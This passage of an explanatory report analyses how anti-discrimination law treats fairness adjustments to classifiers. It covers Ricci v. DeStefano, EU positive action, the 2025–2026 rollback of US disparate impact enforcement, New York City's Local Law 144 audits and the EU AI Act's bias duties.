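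*Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about the discarded test results, shows that good intentions may not protect an employer. New Haven's fire department had feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would lose such a claim before it takes a race-based step to avoid one, and that New Haven had none. A gap in selection rates would not be enough, because it covers only the first step of a claim. Evidence that the test did not predict one group's performance would be much closer to what the Court required.

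The Court left employers free to consider fairness while designing a test. Constraining a classifier during training, before anyone has applied, is closer to this than changing the results afterwards. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral measure intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. An employer might reply that a constraint on error rates aims at equal accuracy, not racial balance. It is uncertain how a court would respond, particularly if the constrained classifier favours one group through proxies, such as hair length in an experiment by Lipton and colleagues.

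In the EU, a threshold that explicitly depends on a protected characteristic looks like direct discrimination, which an organisation can rarely justify. Such a threshold may still be lawful as positive action, a measure that favours a disadvantaged group to achieve equality in practice. Wachter and colleagues cite an even split between Catholic and Protestant police officers in Northern Ireland as a lawful example. The Court of Justice permits such measures but reviews them strictly.

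*The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and co-authors, 2024) argues that many fairness interventions are not positive action. Calling them positive action assumes that the unadjusted classifier is neutral, so any change to it must favour somebody. If the classifier would otherwise discriminate, adjusting it prevents discrimination, which the organisation already has a duty to do.

Two earlier examples suggest where the line might fall. If a credit score runs ten points too low for everyone in Group 2, lowering their threshold by ten points corrects the error and treats equally reliable borrowers alike. Separate detention thresholds that equalised false positive rates in Broward County would treat people with the same estimated risk differently, which is much harder to describe as preventing discrimination unless the risk estimates are themselves biased. An organisation that wants to defend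 separate thresholds in the EU would therefore need evidence of what is wrong with its scores, which a gap in error rates does not provide.

### US federal enforcement in 2026

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directs all agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases based on it (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). The EEOC then removed a 2023 document encouraging employers to check AI tools for adverse impact (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026).

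Agencies have also changed their rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department issued its new rule in December 2025 without public comment, according to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order*. The Department of Transportation followed in June 2026 with a rule that prohibits only intentional discrimination (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026). The Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). These changes matter more because private plaintiffs have been unable to enforce Title VI disparate impact rules in court since 2001.

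For employment, the main change is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026, which concludes that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it pressures employers to take race into account. The opinion would make each step of a claim harder for the worker:

- The worker must prove that the practice itself, and not some outside factor, caused the gap.
- Selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumptively job-related, and an employer is liable only if a practice has no plausible connection to the job.
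- The alternative must be equally effective, and the worker loses if its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

On this reading, employers would rarely need to measure error rates. Equalised odds might help them at the first step, because when it holds, the whole gap in selection rates comes from the gap in recorded base rates, which an employer could call an outside factor. That argument is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the company had not caused the difference in schooling either. The third condition would also be hard to meet with statistics. With 800 qualified applicants, as in the work-sample example, a measured true positive rate of 80% is uncertain by about three points either way, so an employer could call the result debatable.

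The opinion does not bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion leaves Title VII, private claims and state-law claims unchanged. The opinion also does not address age discrimination, for which the Supreme Court has separately recognised disparate impact claims. The EEOC's plan to rescind its 1978 guidelines would remove the standard method for proving that a test is job-related, but employers would still have to prove it. The article says it is unclear whether courts will still find the guidelines' principles persuasive, and advises employers to keep their validation records.

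Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes a very different view of the law. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* argues that the legal test for any screening device, including one that scores résumés, is whether it measures what the job requires. If courts agree, error rates measured against actual job performance will remain valuable evidence, whoever brings the claim.

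### New York City and the EU AI Act

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the audit does not have to measure error rates. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and divides it by the rate for the most selected category. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law does not set a minimum ratio.

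Such an audit would flag the classifier that copied a biased record, because its ratio was 60%, but would miss the company that chose carefully from one group and at random from another, because that company's ratio was 100%.

The EU AI Act of 2024 does not prescribe a fairness metric. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers of these systems must examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose if they strictly need it and meet certain safeguards. Without such data, they often could not calculate error rates by group.

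The Act also requires technical documentation that covers a system's accuracy for the specific groups its developer intends it to be used on. This comes closer to error rates than anything in the New York rules, but overall accuracy is a poor substitute for error rates. Developers also have to report differences between groups but not remove them. As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.
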